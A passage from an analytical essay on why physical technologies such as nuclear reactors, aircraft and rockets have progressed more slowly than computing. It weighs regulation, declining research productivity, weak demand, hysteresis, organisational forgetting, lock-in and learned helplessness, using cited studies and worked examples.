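Regulation accounts for some of the time and cost of building a reactor, but much of both would remain without it. Britain took four to five years to build most of its lightly regulated Magnox reactors, and Chinese companies usually take five to seven. Lighter American rules might therefore cut a reactor trial from ten years to about five.

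Suppose that each trial makes a product 10 per cent better. The improvement over 30 years is then

chips, two trials a year: 1.1^60 ≈ 304-fold

reactors, one trial every ten years: 1.1^3 ≈ 1.33-fold

reactors, one trial every five years: 1.1^6 ≈ 1.77-fold

Lighter rules would more than double the reactor's gain, from 33 to 77 per cent, but would hardly reduce the gap with chips. This supports the weak version of the regulation explanation and counts against the strong one.

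Regulation better explains why engineers have run fewer small experiments. In 1953 engineers at the government's test site in Idaho built a small reactor called BORAX-I, and the next year they deliberately destroyed it to see what would happen if its power ran out of control. The government built about 50 reactors at the site. American engineers later had far fewer chances to experiment like this, partly because the government cut its test programmes and partly because private companies needed licences. The speed of the 2026 test reactor projects suggests that getting permission had been a real obstacle. However, a construction company can't learn how to manage thousands of workers on a large site by building small reactors.

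Rockets fall between chips and reactors in how long it takes to recover from a failure. Even with instant launch approval, SpaceX would have to build another rocket after each one it lost, while software companies can usually undo a bad change within minutes.

### Whether ideas are running out

Perhaps the older fields have simply used up their best ideas. If so, progress should slow even where the rules are light, and researchers should achieve less than they used to. Bloom, van Reenen and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured this as

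research productivity = growth rate ÷ number of researchers

They found that research productivity was falling almost everywhere, including in computing. Doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to an essay in Asterisk, a magazine, density grew by a steady 35 per cent a year from 1971 to 2014, so each researcher's contribution fell by about 7 per cent a year. If only as many researchers as in 1971 had been working on the problems of 2014, density would have grown by

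35 ÷ 18 ≈ 2 per cent a year

which is about as slow as the progress in many physical technologies.

Computing therefore ran into the same difficulty as other fields, but the industry overcame it by hiring more people. Companies could afford to hire them because each new generation of chips sold so well. By contrast, the Department of Energy's budget for nuclear power research had fallen to almost nothing by the late 1990s. Regulation may be partly to blame, since few people will pay to design a reactor they don't expect anyone to build, but weak demand for reactors would have the same effect.

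More researchers would not have made every field as fast as computing. From 1969 to 2009, crop research grew between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop, but yields rose by only about 1.5 per cent a year. Across the 1,757 technologies in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, the number of patents, a rough measure of research effort, explains about 2 per cent of the differences in how fast they improve. Some fields also seem to offer more to discover. *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) cites research that found more opportunities in fields close to science, such as pharmaceuticals, than in pumps and motors.

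Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute that ideas are running out. They linked American firms to their patents over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input had risen, but that firms' average growth had fallen after accounting for growth in their patents. Asterisk reports that in their 2025 draft, the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending had risen by 50 per cent since 1977, although the figure was too uncertain to rule out no change. Breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones, had tripled per research dollar.

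Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) also used patents to measure ideas. They found that the productivity of research workers had risen by about 1 per cent a year, and they think the real shortage is of research equipment and other capital.

The two sides partly disagree about what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues count an idea only if it shows up in growth, so a better seed that farmers don't plant looks like a research failure. Fort and colleagues count patents, but American courts made patents easier to defend in the 1980s and allowed many more on software in the 1990s. Firms may therefore have patented more without having more good ideas. Looking for breakthrough patents reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

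If Fort and colleagues are right, something is keeping good ideas from producing growth. Human Progress, a website that favours lighter regulation, blames permits. It claims that getting a permit for a chip factory in the United States can take three to five years, while building one in Taiwan takes 18 months. But the Taiwanese company TSMC announced its first large Arizona factory in May 2020 and started construction the following year. Asterisk more cautiously lists regulation as one possible cause, alongside the power of established firms and poor financing. Goldschlag, one of the economists behind the new patent study, had earlier found with Tabarrok that federal regulation could not explain the decline in new firms.

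According to AEI's *Social and Physical Theories of Technological Stagnation* (2024), the energy scholar Vaclav Smil considers slow progress normal and the burst of invention in the 19th and early 20th centuries an anomaly. In 2014 he wrote that new energy sources take 50 to 60 years to become dominant and that renewables were spreading no faster than earlier fuels had. Over roughly the next decade, solar power grew from about 1 per cent of the world's electricity to about 7 per cent. Smil may still be right that slow progress is normal, but that doesn't explain why some fields slowed much more than others.

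### Weak demand and cheaper fuels

People buy far more computing when it gets cheaper, because they keep finding new uses for it. Their demand for faster travel and more electricity is more limited. A 1,000-kilometre flight takes a little over an hour at full speed, so doubling the speed would save about 33 minutes of a journey that often takes four hours from door to door.

Cheap rival fuels also reduced demand for reactors. The average US price of natural gas fell from nearly $9 per million British thermal units in 2008 to less than $3 in 2012, just as utilities were planning new nuclear plants. Between 2012 and 2018 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed 14 large reactors. Utilities finished two, stopped building two others in 2017 and never started the remaining ten.

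Those ten reactors are strong evidence that permission alone was not enough. Licensed reactors still faced the cost of complying with the rules during construction, but gas had become so cheap that even a much less expensive reactor would have struggled to compete.

Cheap fuel explains this failed revival better than it explains the original collapse. Utilities stopped ordering reactors in the 1970s, when oil and gas were expensive, although coal was still a serious competitor. Neither cheap gas nor weak demand explains why the finished reactors cost so much.

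### A cultural turn that may have produced the rules

Regulation could also be partly a result of whatever slowed progress. Brink Lindsey (2023), in *The anti-Promethean backlash*, argues that in the 1960s and 1970s rich countries turned against technologies that extend human power over the physical world.

Lindsey traces this backlash to prosperity. As people's incomes became secure, they cared more about their health and surroundings, and they had more to lose. Two world wars and the atomic bomb had already made many of them distrust technology. He thinks the environmental movement was necessary because industry was doing real damage, but that it took on this distrust. As a result, many environmentalists saw technology as the cause of the damage rather than a way to repair it.

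If he is right, the same fears led governments to write strict rules, cut research and expect less from the future. Comparing heavily regulated fields with lightly regulated ones would exaggerate the effect of the rules, because the most strictly regulated fields would also have had less funding and lower expectations. Repealing a rule might achieve little, because a frightened public would demand a new one. Thiel similarly told Kristol that the double standard between bits and atoms was a sign of a wider fear of risk.

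Lindsey's main evidence is a chart from Hall's book. American energy use per person grew by about 2 per cent a year until around 1970 and then levelled off. If that growth had continued for another 50 years, Americans would have used about 2.7 times as much energy each. Lindsey once saw the levelling off as a sign of efficiency, but Hall persuaded him that it was self-inflicted. I find the chart less convincing. Oil became much more expensive in the 1970s, and high prices make people use less energy whatever they think of technology.

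His point about missing products is better. If regulators had stopped semiconductors at the start, economists could have measured how much the rules added to the price of room-sized computers, but not the loss of everything that came later. This is a good reason to distrust low estimates of regulation's cost, though we can't use it to work out the true cost.

Lindsey also cites the economist Charles Jones, who showed that people may choose slower growth as they get richer if they come to value a longer life more than extra consumption. In that case, some of the slowdown was a reasonable choice.

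China offers a partial test, because its government has remained enthusiastic about large physical projects. It has built more than 45,000 kilometres of high-speed railway since 2008, and its reactors are far cheaper than American ones. But its new airliner, the C919, cruises no faster than the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988. Culture and regulation may help explain how much a country builds and at what price, but not why airliners everywhere fly at about the same speed.

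### Electric motors and medical scanners

Physical products that need no approval, and devices that need it but improved quickly, help separate the effect of regulation from the effect of the technology itself. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) gives yearly improvement rates for both.

| What the product mainly does | No approval of the design before sale | Approval before sale |
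|---|---|---|
| Handles information | Computer chips, 36% | MRI scanners, 48%; CT scanners, 37% |
| Handles energy, materials or people | Electric motors, 3%; milling machines, 3% | Aircraft, 12% |

Improvement rates differ much more between the table's rows than between its columns. Motors improved less than a tenth as fast as chips, even though the motor data end in 1993, before American efficiency standards for motors took effect. This is hard to reconcile with the strong version of the regulation explanation, because lifting the approval requirement from other machines would at best have put them in the same position as motors, which already had no such requirement.

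CT and MRI scanners improved quickly despite regulation, partly because they could use the faster chips and better software that the computing industry was producing. The FDA kept MRI scanners in its highest-risk class until 1988, and in the 1970s many American states required hospitals to get permission before buying a CT scanner. The rate of improvement for MRI is based on only six observations between 1980 and 2006, so it can't show whether progress sped up after 1988, but the CT rate is based on 13.

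The aircraft rate covers 1926 to 1975 and measures how many passengers an aircraft can carry and how fast. American designers needed government approval from 1927, when federal certification began. Aircraft therefore improved rapidly under a prior approval system while they could still get much bigger and faster, although the requirements were much simpler in the early decades.

Scanners might have improved faster without the need for approval, as the studies of other medical devices suggest, so these cases don't show that approval is harmless. They are also a poor guide to reactors, because a scanner company can test a new model in a laboratory and sell it to hundreds of hospitals once the FDA clears it. If each scanner had needed its own licence and ten years of construction, better chips would have helped much less.

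## Hysteresis: how a temporary setback can become permanent

A field can stay stagnant after the original cause has gone. Thiel summed up this hysteresis on Conversations with Tyler as "failure begets failure", using nuclear engineering as his example.

Nuclear power offers some evidence of hysteresis, but less than Thiel suggests. American students returned to nuclear engineering within about ten years once the industry's prospects improved. Lost construction experience is a more serious obstacle, because the first company to build again pays more to learn the same lessons than later builders do.

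### What the word means

The physicist James Alfred Ewing coined the word "hysteresis" in the early 1880s to describe how iron responds to magnetism. An iron bar inside a coil of wire becomes magnetic when you switch on a current in the coil. The bar keeps some of its magnetism after you switch the current off, and removing it takes a current in the opposite direction. So when the current is zero, whether the bar is magnetic depends on what happened to it earlier.

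Hysteresis occurs when a system's present state depends on past events, so that a temporary cause leaves a lasting effect. It requires at least two states that are stable under the same conditions, with history determining which one occurs.

Slow adjustment can look like hysteresis for a long time. Suppose that a field recovers a fixed share a of its lost ground each year after a shock. Then

remaining loss after t years = original loss × (1 − a)^t

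If a is 10 per cent, then 12 per cent of the loss remains after 20 years and about 0.5 per cent after 50. The field recovers on its own, even if it looks very depressed in the early years.

A long setback can look like hysteresis when its cause is still acting. Most of the American reactor rules of the 1970s were still in force in 2025, so the long shortage of new reactors doesn't show that the damage outlasted the rules. Testing for hysteresis requires looking at what happens after the cause goes away.

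In 1986, the economists Olivier Blanchard and Lawrence Summers used hysteresis to explain why European unemployment had risen in recessions and then stayed high. Suppose a union bargains for 100 workers, and ten of them lose their jobs in a recession and leave the union. The other 90 may then demand wages at which the company can afford to employ only 90 people, so the ten jobs don't come back when the recession ends.

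Avinash Dixit applied similar reasoning in 1989 to companies entering and leaving a market. Entering usually requires spending that a company can't recover if it leaves, called a sunk cost. A company outside the market will enter only if it expects to earn back that cost as well as its running costs. A company already in the market has paid the sunk cost, so it will stay at a much lower price than it would need to enter.

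### A plant that closes and stays closed

Suppose a plant earns $18 million a year and costs $10 million a year to run. If it closes, reopening it requires a sunk cost equivalent to another $10 million a year. The government then introduces a rule that adds $10 million a year to running costs, and repeals it some years later.

| Situation | Yearly earnings | Yearly cost | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|---|
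| Plant open, no rule | $18 million | $10 million | Keeps it open |
| Plant open, rule in force | $18 million | $20 million | Closes it, expecting the rule to last |
| Plant closed, rule repealed | $18 million | $20 million, including reopening | Leaves it closed |

The rules, price and running costs are the same at the end as at the beginning, but the plant is now closed. An open plant keeps going as long as it costs less than $18 million a year to run, while a closed one reopens only if running costs are below $8 million. Between those figures, an open plant stays open and a closed one stays closed. The plant in the example therefore stays closed even though nobody is discouraged or irrational.

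The result depends on what the owner expects. Suppose that the owner knows that the rule will end after T years, and uses a discount rate of 10 per cent. At that rate, a permanent income is worth ten times its yearly amount. Keeping the plant open costs $2 million a year until repeal and then earns $8 million a year, so the present values in millions of dollars are

losses before repeal = 20 × (1 − 1.1^(−T))

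profits after repeal = 80 × 1.1^(−T)

The profits are larger as long as T is less than about 17 years, so a rule that everyone knows is temporary would close the plant only if it lasted longer than that. This assumes that the plant doesn't wear out and that a bank will lend against a repeal many years away, so real owners would give up sooner.

If the sunk cost of reopening were equivalent to $5 million a year instead of $10 million, the owner would reopen as soon as the rule ended and earn $3 million a year. At the original cost, a single grant of just over $20 million would get the owner to reopen by covering the $2 million yearly shortfall, so a temporary subsidy can undo the lasting effect of a temporary rule.

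The Palisades reactor in Michigan is a real example. Its owner closed it in 2022, and two years later a new owner secured a federal loan of up to $1.52 billion to reopen it. Most of the American reactor industry's problem is harder to fix, because a utility that cancelled a reactor in the 1970s has no plant to reopen.

Dixit's main addition was uncertainty. An owner who thinks prices might recover will keep running a plant at a loss for a while, and one who fears prices might fall again will put off reopening a closed plant. Both kinds of caution widen the range of prices at which open plants stay open and closed plants stay closed.

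### Whether students came back

Thiel's own example is students, and the United States has unusually good data on them. The Department of Energy's Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education (ORISE) has surveyed university nuclear engineering programmes since 1972.

The decline in nuclear engineering students followed the decline in work. American reactor makers received most of their orders before 1975. According to Poberejsky and Gex's study of the Three Mile Island accident, *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (2024), construction permits peaked at 23 in 1974. Enrolment peaked a year later at nearly 3,900, according to ORISE's *Nuclear Engineering Enrollments & Degrees Survey Data 50-Year Trend Assessment, 1966-2015* (2017). Bachelor's degrees peaked at about 865 in 1978, roughly when students who had started in 1974 were graduating. By 2001 they had fallen 86 per cent, to 120.

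The later ORISE figures show a strong recovery.

| Year | Bachelor's degrees | Doctorates |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 120 | 80 |
| 2005 | 268 | 74 |
| 2010 | 443 | 113 |
| 2015 | 652 | 147 |
| 2019 | 622 | 194 |
| 2022 | 454 | 208 |

In 2015 American universities awarded more than five times as many bachelor's degrees in nuclear engineering as in 2001, yet Thiel said that year that "no halfway sane parent" would encourage a child to study the subject.

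Much of this recovery came before utilities started building anything. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) didn't license a new reactor until 2012, but utilities had been planning new plants for several years, and students evidently responded to the prospect of jobs. Enrolment therefore seems to follow the industry's expectations. The later fall fits this too. Many of the students who graduated in 2021 had started in 2017, when Westinghouse went bankrupt and the owners of two half-built reactors in South Carolina abandoned them. The pandemic may also have reduced the number of degrees.

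The number of new graduates planning to work in industry recovered less than the number of degrees. It was 366 in 1975 and 189 in 2015, although the survey's categories had changed somewhat. If a shortage of students had been holding the industry back, employers should have been competing for the extra graduates.

Universities are responding to demand again. *LSU eyes nuclear power engineering major as industry demand builds* (White, 2026) reports that Louisiana State University may turn its nuclear minor into a full major if enough students, teachers and companies want one. Penn State's *$2M DOE grant to fund development of nuclear industry readiness program* cites a projection that the American reactor workforce will grow from about 100,000 to 375,000 by 2050. That would mean adding over 11,000 workers a year, about 25 times the number of nuclear engineering bachelor's degrees awarded in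 2022.

Most of those workers would not need such a degree. A reactor project also needs welders, electricians and site managers, and a university can't teach them what they would have learned by finishing a plant. Someone who was 25 in 1979 is now 72. Only 17 per cent of the industry's workers are over 55, according to ORISE's *Nuclear Engineering Enrollments and Degrees Survey*, so very few people who built the plants of the 1970s are still working.

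### How quickly a company forgets

Organisational forgetting is the loss of production know-how when output slows or stops. In the best-known study of it, from 2000, the economist Lanier Benkard examined how much labour went into each of the 250 or so L-1011 TriStar airliners that Lockheed built from the early 1970s to the mid-1980s.

The labour Lockheed needed to build each aircraft fell at first, as a learning curve would predict, but rose after airlines cut their orders in the mid-1970s. The company delivered about 40 aircraft in 1974 and eight in 1978. Benkard estimated that Lockheed was losing about 39 per cent of its accumulated experience each year. Part of the rise in labour came from the introduction of a shorter version of the aircraft, because workers could apply only some of what they had learned on the original.

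With that rate of forgetting, useful experience changes according to

experience next year = 0.61 × experience this year + aircraft built

At a steady 40 aircraft a year, experience settles at about 103 aircraft. At eight a year it settles at about 21. With the 20 per cent learning rate that is common for aircraft, a fivefold loss of experience raises the cost of each one by

5^0.32 ≈ 1.67, or about 67 per cent

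If production stops completely, less than 1 per cent of the experience is left after ten years.

Other research suggests that the speed of forgetting varies a lot. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple found in 1990 that American shipyards lost know-how even faster while building Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships of the Second World War. Hiring and firing explained little of the loss, which is surprising if know-how is mainly in workers' heads. Peter Thompson reanalysed the shipyards in 2007 and found much slower forgetting. Nobody has a comparable estimate for reactors, because builders complete them too rarely to provide the data.

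Forgetting alone slows recovery but does not make a setback permanent. If Lockheed had gone back to building 40 aircraft a year, the same formula implies that it would have regained over 90 per cent of its lost experience within five years. The damage becomes permanent only if nobody will pay for the expensive early units needed to rebuild that experience.

This can easily happen when several customers each want one large item. Suppose five utilities would each pay up to $8 billion for a reactor, the first reactor will cost $10 billion, and the learning rate is 20 per cent.

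| Reactor | Cost | Gain or loss to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | $10.0 billion | −$2.0 billion |
| 2nd | $8.0 billion | 0 |
| 3rd | $7.0 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| 4th | $6.4 billion | +$1.6 billion |
| 5th | $6.0 billion | +$2.0 billion |

Together the five reactors are worth $2.6 billion more than they cost. But each utility would rather wait for another to go first, so perhaps none will ever order one. The utilities could avoid this by ordering all five together and sharing the cost, or the government could pay for the first.

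The example depends on fast learning. At a learning rate of 10 per cent, the five reactors would cost about $43 billion and be worth $40 billion, so the utilities would be right not to build them. American reactors became more expensive as more were built, although French and South Korean experience suggests that a builder who keeps to one design can do better.

Georgia Power and its partners built the first two American reactors of their design at Vogtle, and the second reportedly cost about 20 per cent less than the first. No American utility immediately followed with another. If reactor builders forget as quickly as Lockheed did, they have already lost about 70 per cent of what they knew when the second reactor opened in 2024.

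Lockheed's history also shows that hysteresis can have causes other than regulation. The company sold almost every L-1011 for less than it cost to build, lost about $2.5 billion, and never made another airliner. Its problems came from weak demand, strong competition and the bankruptcy of its engine supplier, Rolls-Royce, in 1971.

### Reactors descended from submarines

Lock-in occurs when an early design persists because later investment was built around it, even where another design might be better. The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that this happened to nuclear power. The US Navy chose light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water, for its submarines. When utilities became interested in nuclear electricity, engineers already had much more experience with light water than with anything else. The American government then subsidised light-water reactors at home and in Europe,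 extending their lead. They now make up about 90 per cent of the world's nuclear capacity.

A small example shows how an inferior design can win. Suppose that design A costs 100 for the first unit and design B costs 90, and that each becomes 10 per cent cheaper every time its output doubles. If the navy has already bought eight units of A, the next buyer can get A for about

100 × 0.9^3 ≈ 73

but would have to pay 90 for B. The buyer sensibly chooses A, although eight units of B would have brought its cost down to 66. B needs only four units to match A's present price, but somebody has to pay extra for the first three.

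Cowan's theory explains why light water spread so quickly, but it is much harder to show that the other designs were better. The navy tried a sodium-cooled reactor in the submarine *Seawolf* but replaced it with a water-cooled one after a few years. Britain stayed with gas-cooled reactors, and Dungeness B went very badly. France gave up its own gas-cooled design for light water in 1969. Cowan could reply that light water looked better to the French because so many countries had already invested in it, which is the effect he describes.

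The government, as a customer and sponsor, favoured light-water reactors before the safety rules of the 1970s, so regulation was not the original cause of this lock-in. But rules can strengthen it. The NRC wrote many of its detailed requirements for light-water reactors, and a company with a different design has therefore had to show which ones apply and ask for exemptions from others.

Lock-in also can't explain why American light-water reactors became more expensive. South Korea used a closely related design and its costs fell.

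### Neal Stephenson on rockets

The novelist Neal Stephenson made a similar argument about rockets in a 2011 essay for Slate. Large rockets exist, he writes, because of a very unlikely series of events. Hitler poured resources into the V-2, which was a poor weapon for its cost. The atomic bomb arrived at almost the same time, and the United States and the Soviet Union needed a way to deliver much larger bombs to the other side of the world. Stephenson cites an estimate that each country spent $4 trillion on nuclear weapons and missiles. By the time companies wanted to launch satellites, governments had already paid for the rockets, so nobody had much reason to look for a completely different way into space.

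He also describes how the satellite business then adapted to expensive rockets. The physicist Jordin Kare saw this as a loop. Launches were expensive, so owners packed as much as possible into each satellite and built it to last. Such satellites cost so much that owners would trust them only to proven rockets. Since each satellite lasted for years, there were few launches over which to spread a rocket's costs, which kept launches expensive. Insurance made matters worse, because customers could not insure satellites launched on a new rocket with no record of success.

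Regulation is part of this account. Existing launch sites were exempt from some requirements that a new one would face, and American arms rules limited how far rocket engineers could work with foreigners. But Stephenson calls regulation "only one culprit", and blames engineering and management habits, insurance, Congress and accounting at least as much.

His prediction was less successful. He wrote that rockets were "as close to perfect as they're ever going to get" and that a dramatic improvement was physically impossible. SpaceX then cut the price of reaching orbit to about a fifth of its 1970–2000 average. Stephenson was closer to the truth about the thrust engineers can get from a kilogram of fuel, which has improved little. SpaceX saved money by manufacturing rockets more cheaply and reusing them, which no law of physics prevented. It also broke Kare's loop by launching thousands of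 its own relatively cheap satellites.

### Research after Three Mile Island

Poberejsky and Gex argue that the 1979 accident stopped research as well as construction. They compared the United States after the accident with a "synthetic" United States, a weighted average of other countries chosen to resemble the real one before the accident. In 2020 the real country had 96 reactors and the synthetic one had 284, so they conclude that the United States would have had about 200 more reactors without the response to the accident.

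The accident clearly had some effect. At the time, 94 American reactors were under construction, and utilities later cancelled 42 of them. Before the accident, utilities had cancelled only three reactors during construction, but they cancelled 32 from 1980 to 1984.

The figure of 200 is much less convincing, because the real and synthetic United States were already diverging before 1979. During the 1970s the real United States added 41 reactors, while the synthetic one, based on countries including France, Japan and the Soviet Union, added 67. Poberejsky and Gex also left out Belgium, Spain and Sweden because those countries had cut back on reactors too. That makes sense if they were reacting to the accident, but it overstates the loss if they cut back for reasons that also applied in the United States, such as slower growth in demand.

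Their evidence on innovation has a more basic flaw. They found that worldwide patents for "obtaining energy" from radioactive sources fell from about 250 a year to 30 in 1980 and stayed below 50 for two decades. But the US patent office's definition of this category, USPTO's *Obtaining energy from radioactive sources* (2025), excludes fission reactors. It covers devices such as atomic batteries, which turn the heat or radiation of decaying material into electricity. Reactor patents belong to a separate category, where Poberejsky and Gex report no comparable collapse.

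They nevertheless use the missing patents to estimate that new reactors would have reached about 4,000 megawatts by 2020, roughly three times their actual size. The estimate relies on a correlation in which each extra patent in the category goes with almost 7 more megawatts per reactor. The patent count and reactor size both grew until the late 1970s and then stalled, so they would be correlated even if atomic batteries had no effect on reactor size. Reactor size also stalled in countries that kept building, which suggests that engineers had reached a practical limit.

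Public spending is better evidence that research declined. In 2022 dollars, the American government's spending on nuclear research fell from nearly $6 billion in 1979 to about $0.5 billion a year by the late 1990s. Spending on breeder reactors fell from $2.5 billion to $0.1 billion by 1986. But low budgets are a sign of hysteresis only if they outlast their original causes. Breeders were meant to save uranium, which stayed cheap because utilities had built fewer reactors than planned.

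Poberejsky and Gex themselves doubt that the accident drove scientists away, because the number of doctorates in nuclear engineering held steady at about 104 a year from 1975 to 1999. ORISE reports a later low of about 65 in 2002, but universities were still training researchers then. In 2022, the number was the highest since the survey's records began in 1966.

### Hiring abroad and starting from nothing

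A country that has lost the know-how to build reactors can buy it from another country. The United Arab Emirates had never built a power reactor when it hired a South Korean company to build four. Construction began in 2012, the first reactor started supplying electricity in 2020, and all four were operating by 2024. If a country with no nuclear industry can do this, the United States doesn't have to wait for its own industry to relearn everything.

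Hiring abroad solves only part of the problem. A foreign company can bring its design, managers and suppliers, but it usually needs many local workers and has to learn the local rules. The French company that built Finland's Olkiluoto 3 had long experience with reactors, yet the project took 17 years. The arms rules that Stephenson describes also prevent American rocket companies from freely hiring foreign engineers, and because these rules are still in force, they make it harder to recover from an earlier setback.

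SpaceX is the best evidence that a company can break into a stagnant field. Elon Musk's fortune and NASA's contracts covered the sunk cost of entry. Its success is compatible with Thiel's view, since he told Cowen that a few "signal successes" could turn a vicious cycle into a virtuous one, and he praised SpaceX in the same conversation. Many rocket start-ups did raise money after SpaceX succeeded, although none has yet matched its prices.

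These cases suggest rough limits on how long hysteresis can explain a lack of progress. Student enrollment can recover in about ten years, and steady production can restore lost experience in perhaps five. If American utilities order reactors regularly under lighter rules and costs are still as high 15 years later, past failure will no longer be a good explanation.

### Other shocks leave the same result

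Even clear evidence of hysteresis would not show that regulation caused the original damage, because a recession can have the same lasting effect. Suppose the plant in the earlier example never faces a new rule, but its earnings drop from $18 million a year to $8 million during a recession. Its running costs are $10 million a year, so an owner who expects the recession to last closes it. When earnings return to $18 million, reopening still costs $20 million, and the plant stays closed.

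The shock that started a lasting decline should be visible in the years when the field first declined. In American nuclear power, growth in electricity demand slowed after 1973, while interest rates rose and safety rules tightened. Any of these could have started the decline, and together they almost certainly did more than any one alone. If slower demand growth was enough to break up the industry's construction teams, hysteresis would explain why reactors stayed expensive, even if regulation was not the main cause.

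## Learned helplessness: whether a field can give up

Hysteresis can slow a field even when everyone in it behaves sensibly. Thiel has also suggested a psychological cause, that people stop trying because they no longer expect effort to make a difference. There is little direct evidence that this has happened in any branch of engineering, and founders were starting reactor, fusion and supersonic companies well before regulators relaxed the rules.

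### What Thiel said

In his second interview on Conversations with Bill Kristol, in 2016, Thiel said that several decades without a major success induce "a certain amount of learned helplessness". He said research then becomes bureaucratic and political, with grants going to people who are better politicians than scientists and funders rewarding small, safe steps.

Thiel illustrated the mood with a story about a friend considering jobs at big biotech companies. Discoveries were too random to promise, so the pitch to new PhDs was that the company had a better softball team than its rivals. Two years earlier, again on Conversations with Bill Kristol, he had said of safer and cheaper reactors that "if you don't think it can work, it won't happen".

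Ngo and Nixon's compilation reprints the 2016 remark with a few words trimmed. Their selection of key quotations leaves out the sentences just before the remark, where Thiel says such questions are hard to answer and the cause is to some extent "all of the above".

Thiel has also described the events in a different order. He told Cowen that government money politicised science between the 1930s and the 1960s, and that people who were good at writing grant applications then replaced eccentric scientists. If so, the bureaucracy came before the decades of failure and may have caused them without learned helplessness playing any part.

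### The experiments with dogs

The term "learned helplessness" comes from animal research. In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, Seligman and Maier (1967) strapped two groups of eight dogs into harnesses and gave each dog 64 electric shocks. Dogs in the first group could stop each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. Dogs in the second group received shocks of matching length, but pressing the panel did nothing. A third group of eight received no shocks at this stage.

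A day later, the researchers put each dog in a box where it could escape a shock by jumping over a shoulder-high barrier. Each dog had ten trials.

| Experience the day before | Average failures to escape | Dogs that failed at least nine times |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks the dog could stop | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| No shocks | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |
| Shocks the dog could not stop | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |

Pain alone can't explain the result, because the dogs that could stop the shocks did about as well as those that had received none. Seligman and Maier concluded that the other dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. The amount of control an animal has is the difference between two probabilities:

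control = P(shock stops if the dog acts) − P(shock stops if it does not)

A helpless dog behaves as if this difference were still zero when it no longer is.

In a second experiment, dogs that had first learned to jump the barrier kept escaping even after a session of shocks they could not stop. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) found helplessness in people too, and it carried over from one kind of task to another.

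The effect of a single session usually wore off within two or three days, but Seligman and Groves (1970), in *Nontransient learned helplessness*, found that repeated sessions, spaced out over time, left dogs unable to escape a week later. Even a week is very short compared with the decades Thiel was talking about.

### The 2016 revision

In 2016 Maier and Seligman reversed their theory. After years of brain research, mostly on male rats, they concluded that passivity is the default response to prolonged bad experience, and that animals learn that they have control.

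*From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) explains how learned helplessness works in rats. Prolonged shocks activate a group of brainstem cells that release serotonin, which makes a rat passive and fearful. If the rat finds that it can stop the shocks, part of its prefrontal cortex suppresses those cells. When researchers silenced that part of the cortex, rats still learned to stop the shocks by turning a wheel, but they later became as passive as rats that had no control. When researchers activated it in rats that had no control, those rats did not become passive.

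*Is Learned Helplessness Learned*, a 2021 commentary, argues that the evidence for the revision is still insufficient. Baratta and colleagues also report that having control did not protect female rats, apparently because they learned to turn the wheel as a habit.

Applied to engineering, the original theory implies that failure taught engineers that effort was useless, while the revised theory holds that people become passive unless experience has taught them that effort works. If the revision is right, repealing a bad rule would remove a source of failure, but engineers would still need some successes. Seligman, Maier and Geer had already found, in *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog* (1968), that repeatedly making a dog perform the escape response could reduce its helplessness. Their result fits Thiel's hope that a few "signal successes" could revive a field better than it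 fits the idea that helplessness is learned.

The analogy is still loose, because every helpless dog had received the shocks itself, while an engineer who graduated in 2015 did not experience the failures of the 1970s. For a field to stay helpless after its older members retire, teachers, managers or investors would have to pass on their low expectations, and the animal experiments don't test whether this happens.

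### Other reasons to hold back

A field would be helpless in this sense if many people avoided ambitious projects because they underestimated their chances, and kept doing so after their chances had clearly improved.

Suppose that a project costs $100 million and would be worth $1 billion if it succeeded. Engineers have tried 20 such projects and one has worked, so a new attempt is worth about $50 million on average, and staying away is sensible. A reform then raises the true chance of success to 30 per cent, but nobody knows this yet. If ten newcomers try and three succeed, the overall record becomes

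(1 + 3) ÷ (20 + 10) ≈ 13 per cent

An attempt now looks worth about $133 million, even to someone who gives the old failures full weight. Anyone who can raise the money for one and still refuses to try may therefore be helpless. Before the newcomers' results, a sensible engineer would have refused too.

Engineers may hold back because they correctly expect a refusal. *To Apply or Not to Apply*, a 2015 survey of grant applicants, quotes one researcher who applied four years in a row, heard that the proposal had merit, and "finally just gave up". Another decided that applying was a poor use of time. Since most applications fail, both may have been right. If so, they can be expected to start applying again soon after the success rate rises.

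A field can also look timid because its ambitious people have left. Their later careers help to distinguish this from learned helplessness. Helplessness can carry over between tasks, so engineers who learned it in their old field should be timid in their new jobs too. An aerospace engineer who leaves to start a software company has not given up in the psychological sense.

If funders are more cautious than scientists, the proposals they reject should include many bold ones. But applicants may adapt to what funders want. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026), an essay that offers an argument rather than data, describes how successful proposals become templates and exploratory work becomes incremental. If applicants have adapted in this way, they should write bold proposals again once funders reliably pay for them, whereas scientists who have learned helplessness would still not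 write any.

The clearest test of learned helplessness is whether people still hold back after the obstacle is gone. Some past reforms suggest they don't. Companies submitted many more medical devices of certain types as soon as the FDA moved those types to a less strictly regulated class, and Cessna resumed building small aircraft within three years of the change in liability law. The 2017 reform of small-aircraft certification didn't lead to many new designs, but weak demand could explain that.

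In the device study, the firms with the most experience of FDA delays increased their submissions least, which fits helplessness better. However, those firms had been submitting devices all along, so they probably had less room to increase.

### Scientists who narrowly missed a grant

The best evidence on how people respond to failure comes from applicants for medical research grants. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) studied junior scientists who applied to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1990 and 2005. It compared applicants who just missed a grant with similar applicants who just won one. The grants averaged $1.3 million over five years.

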